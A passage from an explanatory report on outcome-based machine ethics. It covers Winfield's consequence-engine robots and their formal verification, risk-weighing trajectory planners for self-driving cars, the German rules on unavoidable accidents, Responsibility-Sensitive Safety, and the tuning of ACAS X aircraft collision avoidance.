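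The physical robot failed to save either of its two stand-ins for people in 42% of its runs, whereas the robot in the grid model always saved at least one person. A rescue in the grid took a single step, so the robot could not lose time by changing direction halfway. Because the model left out this cause of the physical robot's failures, no proof about the model could have revealed them.

The researchers then checked the engine without any grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four results: the person falls in, the robot falls in, the person has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. For every case, they proved statements such as these:

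- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the person in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, every other action would put the person or the robot in the hole or involve the person in a collision.

These results show that the engine applies its order of priorities correctly to whatever predictions it receives. They hold whether or not the simulator is accurate, so they are not evidence that it is. If the simulator wrongly predicted that a person would stop, the engine could let them fall without violating either property.

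Dennis and colleagues list further limits. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot recognise that a harmless action now will leave it with only harmful ones later. It judges a given result equally bad in every context. It also cannot accept a trivial harm to a person to prevent a disaster for the robot, for example by letting the robot move slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction.

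Bremner and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2015 paper, later criticised that work because it checked a rebuilt version of the engine. The original engine was Python code closely interwoven with the rest of the robot's software, and extracting an accurate model from it was hard.

### Ordered rules, a planner and a recorder

The 2019 design by Bremner and colleagues brought the proof closer to the software that controlled the robot and abandoned the single score. They wrote that explanations, meaning reasons like those people give for their own actions, are often hard to extract from utility functions and virtually impossible to extract from opaque techniques such as neural networks. A single score also makes model checking harder, because a number that can take any value creates too many situations to search.

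This concession is notable because the group includes the main author of the consequence engine. The group did not test it by asking people to interpret either kind of explanation, and reward decomposition can recover some of the detail that a total hides. Their new robot was still outcome-based. It simulated each option and compared the predicted results, but one at a time and in a fixed order instead of adding them up.

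The order follows Asimov's three laws, which the team chose because they are simple and well known, not because they considered them a good moral code. The robot first compares how close each option would bring the person to danger. If options tie, it compares how well they obey any order it has received. If they still tie, it compares how much danger they pose to the robot itself. Each comparison uses a threshold. With a safe distance of 1.5 metres, for example, options that keep the person 1.6 and 2 metres from danger count as equally good. Small measurement errors can therefore change the robot's choice only near the threshold.

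The thresholds also matter morally. Bremner and colleagues point out that a high threshold for the robot's own danger would make it more likely to protect itself. Someone could therefore corrupt this robot by changing a number, as with the shell-game assistant.

The consequence engine of 2014 had to try every point on a grid, which would be impractical in most real settings. The new robot normally simulates only the options that its own controller proposes. If all of these would leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three places where the robot could intercept the person: the earliest point on the person's path that it can reach in time, and two points further along. The researchers wrote this method for one scenario and expected that others would need a better one.

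The simulator's predictions rely on strong assumptions about people: they walk in a straight line, are always heading for one of the objects in the arena, do not know which objects are dangerous, and stop within half a metre of the robot.

The team tested the design with two NAO robots and two objects, one of which they designated as dangerous.

| Test | Stand-in for the person | Robot's task | What the robot did |
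|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | Go to the dangerous object, with no order from the person | Went to the safe object instead |
| Obedience | Stands still | Go to the dangerous object, on the person's order | Obeyed |
| Rescue | Walks towards danger | Go to the safe object | Intercepted the person, then went to the safe object |
| Rescue against orders | Walks towards danger | Go to the dangerous object, on the person's order | Intercepted the person first, then obeyed |
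| Rescue with extra rules | Walks towards danger | Go to the safe object | Intercepted the person later, at a point that allowed more waiting time |

In the last test, the extra rules made the robot prefer a long wait at the meeting point if the person was far from danger, and a short walk if the person was close to it. A long wait leaves room for errors in the predicted walking times, and a short walk reduces the risk that the robot will fall. The robot intercepted the stand-in nearer the danger than before, but met the stand-in on its path instead of approaching from the side. The researchers had also reduced the safe distance to one metre for this test because the arena was small.

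The researchers describe one run of each test in detail and say it is representative of several runs. The robot walked at 4 centimetres a second and the stand-in at 2, which gave the robot plenty of chances to intercept.

An "ethical black box" recorded what happened, as a flight recorder does in an aircraft. Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed the device for robots in 2017. It stores timestamped records of the robots' positions, the options the robot considered, the predicted results of each, the robot's beliefs, the rules it applied and the outcome of every comparison.

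The record for the rescue test shows how this can answer a contrastive question. The robot could go to either of the two objects or to one of three interception points. Going to either object or to the furthest interception point would have let the stand-in get within 1.5 metres of danger. The other two points were safe enough for the stand-in but not for the robot, and the robot chose the one further from danger. That comparison is a short answer to anyone who asks why the robot went there and not to the next point along the path. The record cannot show that 1.5 metres was the right threshold, and the researchers did not test whether someone without their training could read it. They argue that outsiders should have access to such records, whereas the makers of partly autonomous cars had kept similar data for their own experts.

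### What the 2019 proofs establish

The team wrote the robot's decision rules with its own Python library, and a program translated them into a form the model checker could search. This removed much of the manual rebuilding that had weakened the 2015 work. However, the model checker still analysed a translation, and it treated the surrounding Python code only as a source of inputs, without analysing how that code produced them.

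They proved three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws. Suppose the robot has selected option A when option B was also available.

- **Safety of people.** Either A does not put the person in significant danger, or B would put them in greater danger.
- **Obedience.** If A leaves the robot further from the place it was ordered to go than B would, then B would put the person in more danger.
- **Self-preservation.** If A puts the robot in more danger than B would, then B would either leave the robot much further from its objective or bring the person much closer to danger.

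With two options, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states of the model. With three options, the researchers stopped the model checker after a week without a result. The search included every combination of comparisons, even impossible ones in which A is safer than B, B is safer than C and C is safer than A. No option is best in such a cycle, so the robot selects nothing.

The researchers therefore assumed that comparisons are consistent, so that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. They also assumed that the robot's overall ranking contains no cycles. The three proofs then took between 64 and 76 hours each and covered about 1.7 million states. Under the same assumptions, the model checker confirmed that the robot always eventually selects one of the three options.

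In their supplementary proofs, Bremner and colleagues justify these assumptions informally by noting that distances and times are consistent. But the proofs also require that no two options have the same value on any measure. This excludes cases like the 2014 dilemma, in which two people were in equal danger. Even without an exact tie, a robot could satisfy all the properties at every step and still switch back and forth between two people until both had fallen, because the properties concern only one decision at a time.

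Bremner and colleagues consider three options sufficient because the planner adds three interception points. In their own rescue tests, however, the robot compared five, because it also kept the two that its controller had proposed. The informal argument about consistent comparisons gives some reason to expect the properties to hold for five options, but the model checker did not confirm this.

As in 2015, the proofs cover the robot's choices but not its predictions. The researchers accept that in an unpredictable world nobody can prove that a robot always does the right thing, but say they can show "its actions are taken for the right reasons". If the simulator places the person two metres from danger when the true distance is 20 centimetres, the robot can choose for the right reasons and still let the person come to harm. For the proofs' assumptions, such as consistent comparisons, the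 team points to a method that monitors a robot in use and detects when an assumption no longer holds.

Formal verification also takes the moral priorities as given. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses the 2015 work alongside an "ethical Turing test" from the Andersons, who created JEREMY. The test compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. A robot could pass every formal check and still fail this test, because the checks establish only that it follows its priorities, not that anyone should want them. Researchers still use the hazard scenario to develop formal methods, and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) formalises and verifies a version of it, among other systems.

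### Why Winfield doubts that anyone should build them

In 2025, Winfield wrote that no ethical robots (machines that reason explicitly about ethics) were in real use and that this was unlikely to change for some years. The experiments were far from practical use. None involved a human participant. People walk at about 1.4 metres a second, 20 times as fast as the e-puck stand-in and 70 times as fast as the NAO. External cameras located all the robots, and the researchers told the robots where the dangers were.

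The stand-ins also behaved almost exactly as the simulators assumed, because the same researchers had programmed both. A pedestrian who sees a robot approaching might stop, speed up or step around it. The successful rescues therefore show that prediction and scoring can work together quickly enough to control a physical machine, but they reveal little about how often such a machine would help a real person.

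Winfield's doubts, however, are about what would happen if the technology worked. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) records his change of mind. Two years earlier, he had thought that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. The 2016 version of the paper on the shell game still advocated them, provided that laws and regulation prevented misuse. By 2018, he and Vanderelst had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, even with strong regulation. They gave three reasons:

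- **Dishonest manufacturers.** A company could build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. Technical measures cannot prevent this, although ethical standards and the fear of exposure may discourage it.
- **Adjustable settings.** If users or support engineers can change a robot's ethics, they may choose harmful settings deliberately or by mistake. Manufacturers could prevent this by fixing the settings permanently.
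- **Hacking.** An attacker who reached the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars could turn the cars into weapons. Vanderelst and Winfield consider this the most serious risk.

Encryption would help against hackers, and so would requiring each robot to confirm its rules with a secure server. If the check failed, the robot would keep running without its ethical layer. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that either measure would stop a determined attacker, who might steal the keys.

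They concede that hackers can also attack cars without explicit ethics, but argue that such cars are much harder to turn into weapons. This argument seems stronger for the shell-game assistant than for a car. The assistant could not predict the player without its ethical layer, but a driverless car has to predict pedestrians' movements to avoid hitting them. It therefore already has much of what an attacker would need, even without an ethical layer. The risk of hacking is then a reason to protect everything that ranks the car's options, and only partly a reason to leave ethics out.

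Winfield also considers the ethics of the people who design and sell robots more urgent than ethics inside the machines. He and Vanderelst hold that humans are always responsible for a robot's behaviour. In a March 2026 interview for Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026), he discussed his work on new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.

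## Outcome-based planning in self-driving cars

A self-driving car distributes risk whenever it chooses its position on the road. If it moves left to give a cyclist more room, it gets closer to oncoming traffic. An outcome-based planner combines predictions of what other road users will do with estimates of how much harm each possible collision would cause.

### Scoring a path

The planner generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds. For each path u and each road user i, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm:

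Rᵢ(u) = pᵢ(u) × Hᵢ(u)

Harm H runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst injury). The planner adds up the risks of each path, giving some more weight if the designer chooses, and follows the path with the lowest total until it plans again a moment later.

Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist (path A) or swing out towards an oncoming car (path B). A collision with the cyclist would do harm of 0.6 to the cyclist and none to the passenger. A collision with the oncoming car would do harm of 0.3 to its driver and to the passenger. The table uses invented collision probabilities, in chances per million.

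| Road user | Risk on path A | Risk on path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 |
| Oncoming driver | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 |
| Passenger | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 |
| Total | 66 | 84 |
| Highest individual risk | 60 | 30 |

Path A has the lower total risk, but it puts most of that risk on the cyclist. A planner that minimises the total takes path A, and one that minimises the risk to the worst-off person takes path B.

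Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that combines several such principles. Its cost for risk has four terms:

- **Overall risk:** the average risk per road user, which is 22 on path A and 28 on path B.
- **Equality:** the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which is 38 on path A and 4 on path B.
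- **Worst case:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- **Responsibility:** a deduction for the risk to people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

If the first two terms have equal weight, path B has the lower score (32, against 60 for path A), so the car swings out. It passes close to the cyclist only if the weight on equality is less than about 18% of the weight on overall risk. The worst-case term does not affect this choice, because a collision with the cyclist is possible on both paths and would do the same harm.

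The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. A limit of 50 per million would exclude path A because of the risk to the cyclist. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner still picks one, using only the risk terms and ignoring comfort and travel time. This makes the limit weaker than a strict constraint, but it means the car always has an action to take.

Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from the masses and speeds of the road users, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle. They fitted the estimates to US crash records. When a 1,000-kilogram car and a 2,000-kilogram car collide at a closing speed of 15 metres a second, their formula gives a change in speed of 10 metres a second for the lighter car and 5 for the heavier one, so the people in the lighter car get a higher harm score. The researchers deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

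### Writing duties as constraints

The engineers Gerdes and Thornton proposed a mixed design that depends less on predicting injuries. Many vehicle controllers already minimise a cost function. A simple one is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the intended path and the squared change in steering angle. Gerdes and Thornton observed that minimising such a function works like consequentialist reasoning, while limits on the permitted solutions work like deontological rules. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, uses the same parallel to justify design choices.

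Gerdes and Thornton would treat avoiding collisions as a constraint. A designer could instead penalise a collision a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, but such unequal weights can make the calculation unstable and the steering abrupt. The weights also make the designer's priorities hard to see. Gerdes and Thornton suggested replacing Asimov's laws, which require a robot to recognise harm, with an order of priority that needs only a rough classification of objects: the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then everything else.

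One argument for treating traffic laws as costs rather than strict constraints is that drivers already balance them against other aims. For example, people cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked van.

In simulations, an obstacle blocked a self-driving car's lane. When the lane boundaries were strict constraints, the car stopped and stayed there, which made the obstruction longer for everyone behind. When crossing a boundary only incurred a penalty, the car could go around through the other lane if no traffic was coming, or use the shoulder. The choice between a penalty and a constraint therefore changed what the car did, but the simulations did not measure whether either version would cause fewer injuries.

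Strict constraints can conflict, as when a car can't avoid both a pedestrian and a van. The controller then has no permitted solution, so Gerdes and Thornton propose replacing each constraint with a very high penalty for violating it, which lets the car break the least important one. Under their design, the car follows fixed rules in ordinary traffic and weighs outcomes when a collision is unavoidable.

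### Simulations of shared risk

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to the car itself, and a "standard" planner, which ignored risk. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested, but left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

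Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the analysis concentrated on the 100 highest values for each group. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one had these effects:

| Group | Change in the highest risks |
|---|---|
| People in the self-driving car | Similar, with a small increase |
| All other road users | Clearly lower |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Lower by the largest margin |

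Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the other groups, because a collision hurts them more. The simulated accidents were weaker evidence for the ethical planner, since the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

The comparison shows that a planner can shift risk away from vulnerable people without making its passengers much worse off. It does not show that weighing outcomes works better than following good rules, because neither of the other planners was a rule-based planner designed for safety. The selfish planner is still a realistic comparison, since surveyed people have said they would prefer to ride in a car that protects them.

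Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the 2022 planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have precise data on its own path, but the other driver does not know where it is going. This objection about uncertainty is stronger than their second, that the planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt. The second seems too harsh, because the planner's harm formula does distinguish light vehicles from heavy ones and pedestrians from drivers.

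Their own planner estimates the risk twice, once using the car's uncertainty about the others and once using the others' uncertainty about the car. They compared three versions: an egoistic planner that minimised the first estimate, an altruistic one that minimised the second, and a collective one that minimised the average. They ran 683 scenarios involving T-junctions, merging lanes and a US highway, at three levels of uncertainty.

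Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the other road users' risk scores by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting the other road users better than the collective planner.

This method also favors predictable driving. In one merging scenario, the collective planner had the car accelerate into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly certain about the car's movements. When they were less certain, the car slowed down and took a wider gap further back. The hole robot's rule did not account for whether bystanders could tell what the robot was about to do.

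However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of how people predict what a self-driving car will do are still at an early stage. Their simulated traffic also did not react to the car. The percentages refer to the same kind of risk score that the planners minimise, so they don't translate directly into injuries prevented.

### Ranking people when harm is unavoidable

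*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for situations in which every option would hurt someone. Each road user has a claim on the car that grows with how badly they would be hurt. Each also has a "valence", a rank that reflects whom the public thinks the car should protect. A "moral profile" determines how the car weighs its passengers' claims against everyone else's.

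In one example, a car can hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest rank, and the car's own passengers have the lowest. Under a profile called risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked person unless this would put its passengers at risk of severe injury. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this would severely injure someone of higher rank.

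| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres a second (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres a second (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every collision counts as severe, so the altruistic profile switches to minimising harm to the passengers. Hitting the pedestrian would not hurt them, but the car has a 10% chance of sliding into the other car (harm 8.77) and a 10% chance of hitting the wall (harm 15.80). The expected harm to the passengers is

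0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46

This compares with 7.02 for aiming at the other car and 12.64 for aiming at the wall. Each choice has a short and faithful explanation, but someone who knew only the profile's name would probably predict the opposite of what the car does at 54 km/h. The car's choice under this profile switches when hitting the wall would change its speed by more than 7.78 metres a second, the threshold for a severe frontal collision. Near that threshold, a slight error in measuring speed could decide whether the car hits the pedestrian.

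Evans and colleagues based their sample ranking on age and type of road user, putting young pedestrians first. They left the choice of criteria open and warned that some would have side effects. If cars chose to hit helmeted motorcyclists because they were more likely to survive, riders would have a reason not to wear helmets.

### What German rules forbid

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated and connected driving prohibited "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. Evans and colleagues, who quote this wording, accept that the rule would leave little more than categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian", although a ranking by vulnerability might still be allowed.

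A 2021 German federal government bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, proposed moving driverless vehicles from trials to regular operation in defined areas, and it became law that year. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires these vehicles to have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

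| Weighting in an unavoidable accident | Position under the German rules |
|---|---|
| Age, gender or disability | The commission and the statute both forbid it |
| Property ahead of human life | The commission and the statute both forbid it |
| Number of people | The commission forbids offsetting victims against each other, but says general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable; section 1e does not mention numbers |
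| Passengers ahead of bystanders | The commission says that people who help to create the risk must not sacrifice those who do not |
| Speed and angle of impact | Neither expressly forbids it |

These rules exclude the sample ranking by age but not the harm model that Geisslinger and colleagues use. They also leave many decisions in ordinary driving unsettled. Section 1e's ban on using personal characteristics applies when the system cannot avoid endangering a life, so it does not determine how a car should divide the space between a cyclist and oncoming traffic.

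The ban has roots in German constitutional thinking about human dignity. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2020) sets out the objection that all people have equal worth and nobody may reduce a person to a mere object or a replaceable quantity. Allowing algorithms to decide who lives could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more. The objection is strongest against rankings of people and weaker against a planner that counts everyone equally, though such a planner may still sacrifice one person for several others.

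### A safety model built on responsibility

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took a different approach at the company Mobileye. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, does not ask which path has the lowest expected harm. It defines what a careful driver must do, so that a car that complies never causes an accident, although another driver may still crash into it. It formalises five rules:

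1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Give way when necessary, and do not insist on having right of way.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the model calculates a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it might still accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the longest distance the rear car could travel before stopping, and the last term gives the shortest distance the front car could travel before stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

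Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared and b is 4. The required gap then depends on how hard the car in front might brake:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front (B) | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 6 metres per second squared | 32 metres |
| 8 metres per second squared | 40 metres |
| 10 metres per second squared | 45 metres |
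| No limit (it could stop instantly) | 65 metres |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that keeps this distance, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short, never hits the car in front. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B or reverses. A higher B makes the guarantee more reliable but slows traffic, so the researchers want regulators to set B. Like the designer of a cost function, the regulators would have to weigh safety against mobility, but they would do so once and in public.

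They give several reasons for preferring such a model to evidence from driving data alone. A system developed purely from data is hard to interpret, and if a car kills someone, people need to know why. A constraint of this kind is also efficient to check, because the car can work out the requirement for each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest one, without predicting how a seemingly safe action might lead to a crash much later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* found a similar advantage for rules that name actions over rules that refer to effects.

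The rules are also useful for explaining who is to blame. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) supplements the mathematical proof with an informal argument that the car has met its responsibilities, and says such arguments are valuable for explaining accidents to the public and assigning liability. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the model in a logic of duties, in which the car must avoid driving aggressively but may drive assertively. Engineers can then derive consequences that the equations leave implicit.

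The model only limits what a car may do. When staying in lane and overtaking are both safe, the car needs another way to choose between them. Mobileye's paper describes a planner that estimates the long-term quality of each available action and picks the one with the highest estimate, so the complete system combines fixed limits with outcome-based choice. The model also assigns responsibility without taking into account who would be hurt most. Two lawful paths may both satisfy it even if one exposes a cyclist to twice the risk, and a planner that ranks outcomes could then choose the better path.

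### Moving risk from one group to another

A planner can reduce the total number of injuries and still leave some people worse off. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) argue that engineers must explicitly justify transferring risk to those people, even if overall risk falls. They imagine a car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid a collision. Smaller pedestrians would then bear a disproportionate share of the remaining risk.

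Suppose a city has 100 traffic injuries a year and can choose among three planners that would each reduce the number to 70.

| Planner | Car occupants injured | Pedestrians injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, for comparison | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Planner that favours occupants | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Planner with equal improvement | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Planner with equal outcomes | 35 | 35 | 70 |

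A rule that minimises total injuries ranks the three patterns equally, although the first results in five more pedestrian injuries than human driving does. Menon and Alexander call the other two "fairness in improvement", which aims for similar reductions in each risk, and "fairness in outcome", which aims for similar levels of risk. They expect designers to combine approaches, because no single one will suit every risk.

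Lack of consent makes the transfer of risk harder to defend, since a passenger chooses to get into the car but a pedestrian may not know how it ranks their safety. Menon and Alexander suggest that the car's certification could include an explanation of its ethical behaviour. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, describe the conflict as one between maximising safety across a group and giving each person an equal right to safety. They propose a written argument showing how benefits and risks fall on each group, so that one group does not get the benefits while another bears the harm.

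An outcome-based planner makes such an argument easier to write, because its designers can report the predicted risk for every group. A rule-based car also transfers risk, for example by keeping to the centre of its lane when a cyclist is beside it, but perhaps nobody has calculated how much.

### What a fleet's safety record can show

Crash statistics are the most direct evidence of how safe self-driving cars are, but collecting enough data takes a great deal of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one. To be 95% confident that a car with no fatal accidents is safer than a human driver, its makers would need about three million hours of driving, or 90 million miles at 30 miles an hour.

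Waymo, a US robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025, so comparisons with human drivers are now feasible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a higher standard, a thousandfold improvement over human drivers, which would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate. They would restart the count after any change to the planning software, because it could introduce a new fault.

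Even a convincing safety record reflects the service's sensors, maps, speeds, routes and remote staff as well as its decision rule. A car that never gets drunk or looks at a phone could be safer than a person under almost any sensible rule. Different rules also lead to the same action most of the time. If a child runs into an empty road, a planner that minimises harm and one that forbids collisions will both brake. A record made up mostly of such cases is weak evidence about which rule the car used or whether another would have done better.

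To isolate the effect of the rule, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. Geisslinger's and Tolksdorf's teams did this in simulation. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator accurate for one planner can be wrong for another, because the new planner may confuse human drivers by behaving oddly, in ways the simulator does not include. This limitation matters for both teams' results because their simulated drivers did not react to the car.

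### How deployed cars decide

Companies have published only partial accounts of how their cars make decisions. Menon and Alexander report that Google prioritized avoiding people not protected by a vehicle, which is a ranking by vulnerability. Google also programmed its early cars to exceed the speed limit where this was safer, so it weighed obeying that law against safety. Neither statement specifies how much extra risk to a passenger Google would allow to protect a pedestrian.

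Since then, companies have relied more on planners learned from data. Waymo has described a large learned model that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car, with a separate onboard check on those paths. Tesla has said that neural networks trained on driving video replaced most of the hand-written driving code in version 12 of its driver-assistance software. These accounts describe the systems' general structure, but outsiders cannot tell from them how the cars weigh one person's risk against another's.

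A learned planner does not have to use an outcome-based rule. If engineers train it to imitate human drivers, it learns which path a person would probably take, and it may never calculate expected harm. It can still distribute risk unevenly. Menon and Alexander discuss a car that positions itself closer to a small car than to a truck, as human drivers typically do, to protect its own occupants. A planner trained on human driving could pick up this habit, and inspectors would have no explicit weight for small cars to find and question.

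If engineers instead train the planner with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, they choose those numbers according to how they value the outcomes. The trained network may not act on those values in unfamiliar situations, as happened with Dargasz's agents when people stood in new places. An inspector would therefore need to both see the rewards and penalties and test the car's behavior, for example by measuring how much room it leaves for cyclists, small cars and trucks on the same road.

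## Aircraft collision avoidance

Kochenderfer's claim that computed decisions can be safer than those people design unaided rests on ACAS X, a family of collision-warning systems for aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations developed it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It was intended to replace TCAS II, which used hand-written logic and was already installed on large airliners worldwide, so engineers could run both systems on the same encounters and compare the results.

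### TCAS II and its hand-written rules

After airliners collided with small aircraft over San Diego in 1978 and near Los Angeles in 1986, the US Congress required airliners to carry a collision avoidance system. The system, TCAS II, sends a radio query to nearby aircraft every second and uses the replies to estimate their distance, direction and altitude. It first announces "Traffic, Traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn.

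Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the main steps of its logic:

1. Extend both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and by how much they will miss each other.
2. Issue an advisory if both numbers are small.
3. Model a climb and a descent, each starting after the pilot has taken five seconds to react, and choose the direction that gives more separation.
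4. Choose the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough separation.

TCAS II therefore also predicts outcomes, but it considers only one future for each manoeuvre and compares it with fixed thresholds. Many other rules compensate for sensor errors and for pilots who react unexpectedly.

The rules in TCAS failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told the pilots of one aircraft to climb and those of the other to descend, but the crew told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Telling the other crew to climb instead would have prevented the collision, but the logic did not allow that reversal. Engineers later wrote a modification for this situation. Such changes take a long time to make. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of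 TCAS contained few changes but still took nearly six years to develop and validate.

TCAS also alerts pilots who are in no danger. In US monitoring data, more than 80% of its advisories came during normal operations. About half came when one aircraft was deliberately passing 500 feet above or below another in good visibility.

### How ACAS X chooses

ACAS X replaces most of the hand-written rules with a Markov decision process, the kind of model the Utilibot's planner was meant to use. A state describes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and the advisory already in force. For each possible advisory, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. It allows for a wide range of pilot reaction times instead of assuming five seconds.

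The designers then assign a very large cost to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign a small cost to issuing an advisory and an extra cost to reversing or strengthening it. The system chooses the advice with the lowest expected cost, which is the same as maximising expected utility with costs as negative utilities.

A computer works out the best advice for every state before the aircraft takes off. It starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the cost of each state is known, and works backwards in time. In each earlier state, the expected cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the probability-weighted average cost of the states that might follow. The computer stores the results in a table and uses them to calculate the preceding time step.

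This method, called dynamic programming, avoids simulating each sequence of events separately. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the possible sequences outnumber the particles in the universe, yet a desktop computer finished the calculation in about ten minutes. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and looks it up in the table to select its advice.

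Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at almost the same altitude, and it is not yet clear which will pass above the other. A near collision carries a penalty of 10,000, an advisory 10 and a reversal 50. The penalties and probabilities in this example are invented.

| Action | Advisory | Reversal | Near collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 10 | 10% × 50 = 5 | 0.05% × 10,000 = 5 | 20 |
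| Alert at the next update | 10 | 0 | 0.3% × 10,000 = 30 | 40 |

Suppose alerting now carries a penalty of 20 and alerting later carries a penalty of 40, because the pilots would have less time. If the system waits, the aircraft may drift apart and need no advisory. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 40*q*, where *q* is the probability that they will still be in conflict. The system waits when *q* is below 0.5 and alerts now when it is above. For example, the expected penalty of waiting is 8 at *q* = 0.2, so the system waits, and 24 at *q* = 0.6, so it alerts now.

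The penalty for a reversal is meant to spare pilots confusing advice, but raising it can make the system less safe. If the designers raise it to 150, alerting immediately carries a penalty of 30, and the system waits whenever *q* is below 0.75. At *q* = 0.6, this change increases the probability of a near collision from 0.05% to 0.18%.

Optimisation also led ACAS X to delay some advisories when another aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, to determine which aircraft ends up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and the delay in ACAS X surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

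### How the designers tuned the costs

Holland and colleagues adjusted the penalties until the system behaved acceptably, because nobody can measure how many confusing advisories are as bad as one near collision. In each of nine rounds over fifteen months, they computed a new table, simulated it, compared it with TCAS and asked experts what to change.

The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Each choice had the lowest expected cost at the time, so the pattern resembles the hole robot's repeated turning between two people. The designers raised the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost, which works as a constraint.

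Early versions also issued more climb and descend advisories than TCAS, though fewer advisories overall. The team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. Later versions replaced many of these advisories with gentler ones, such as instructions to level off.

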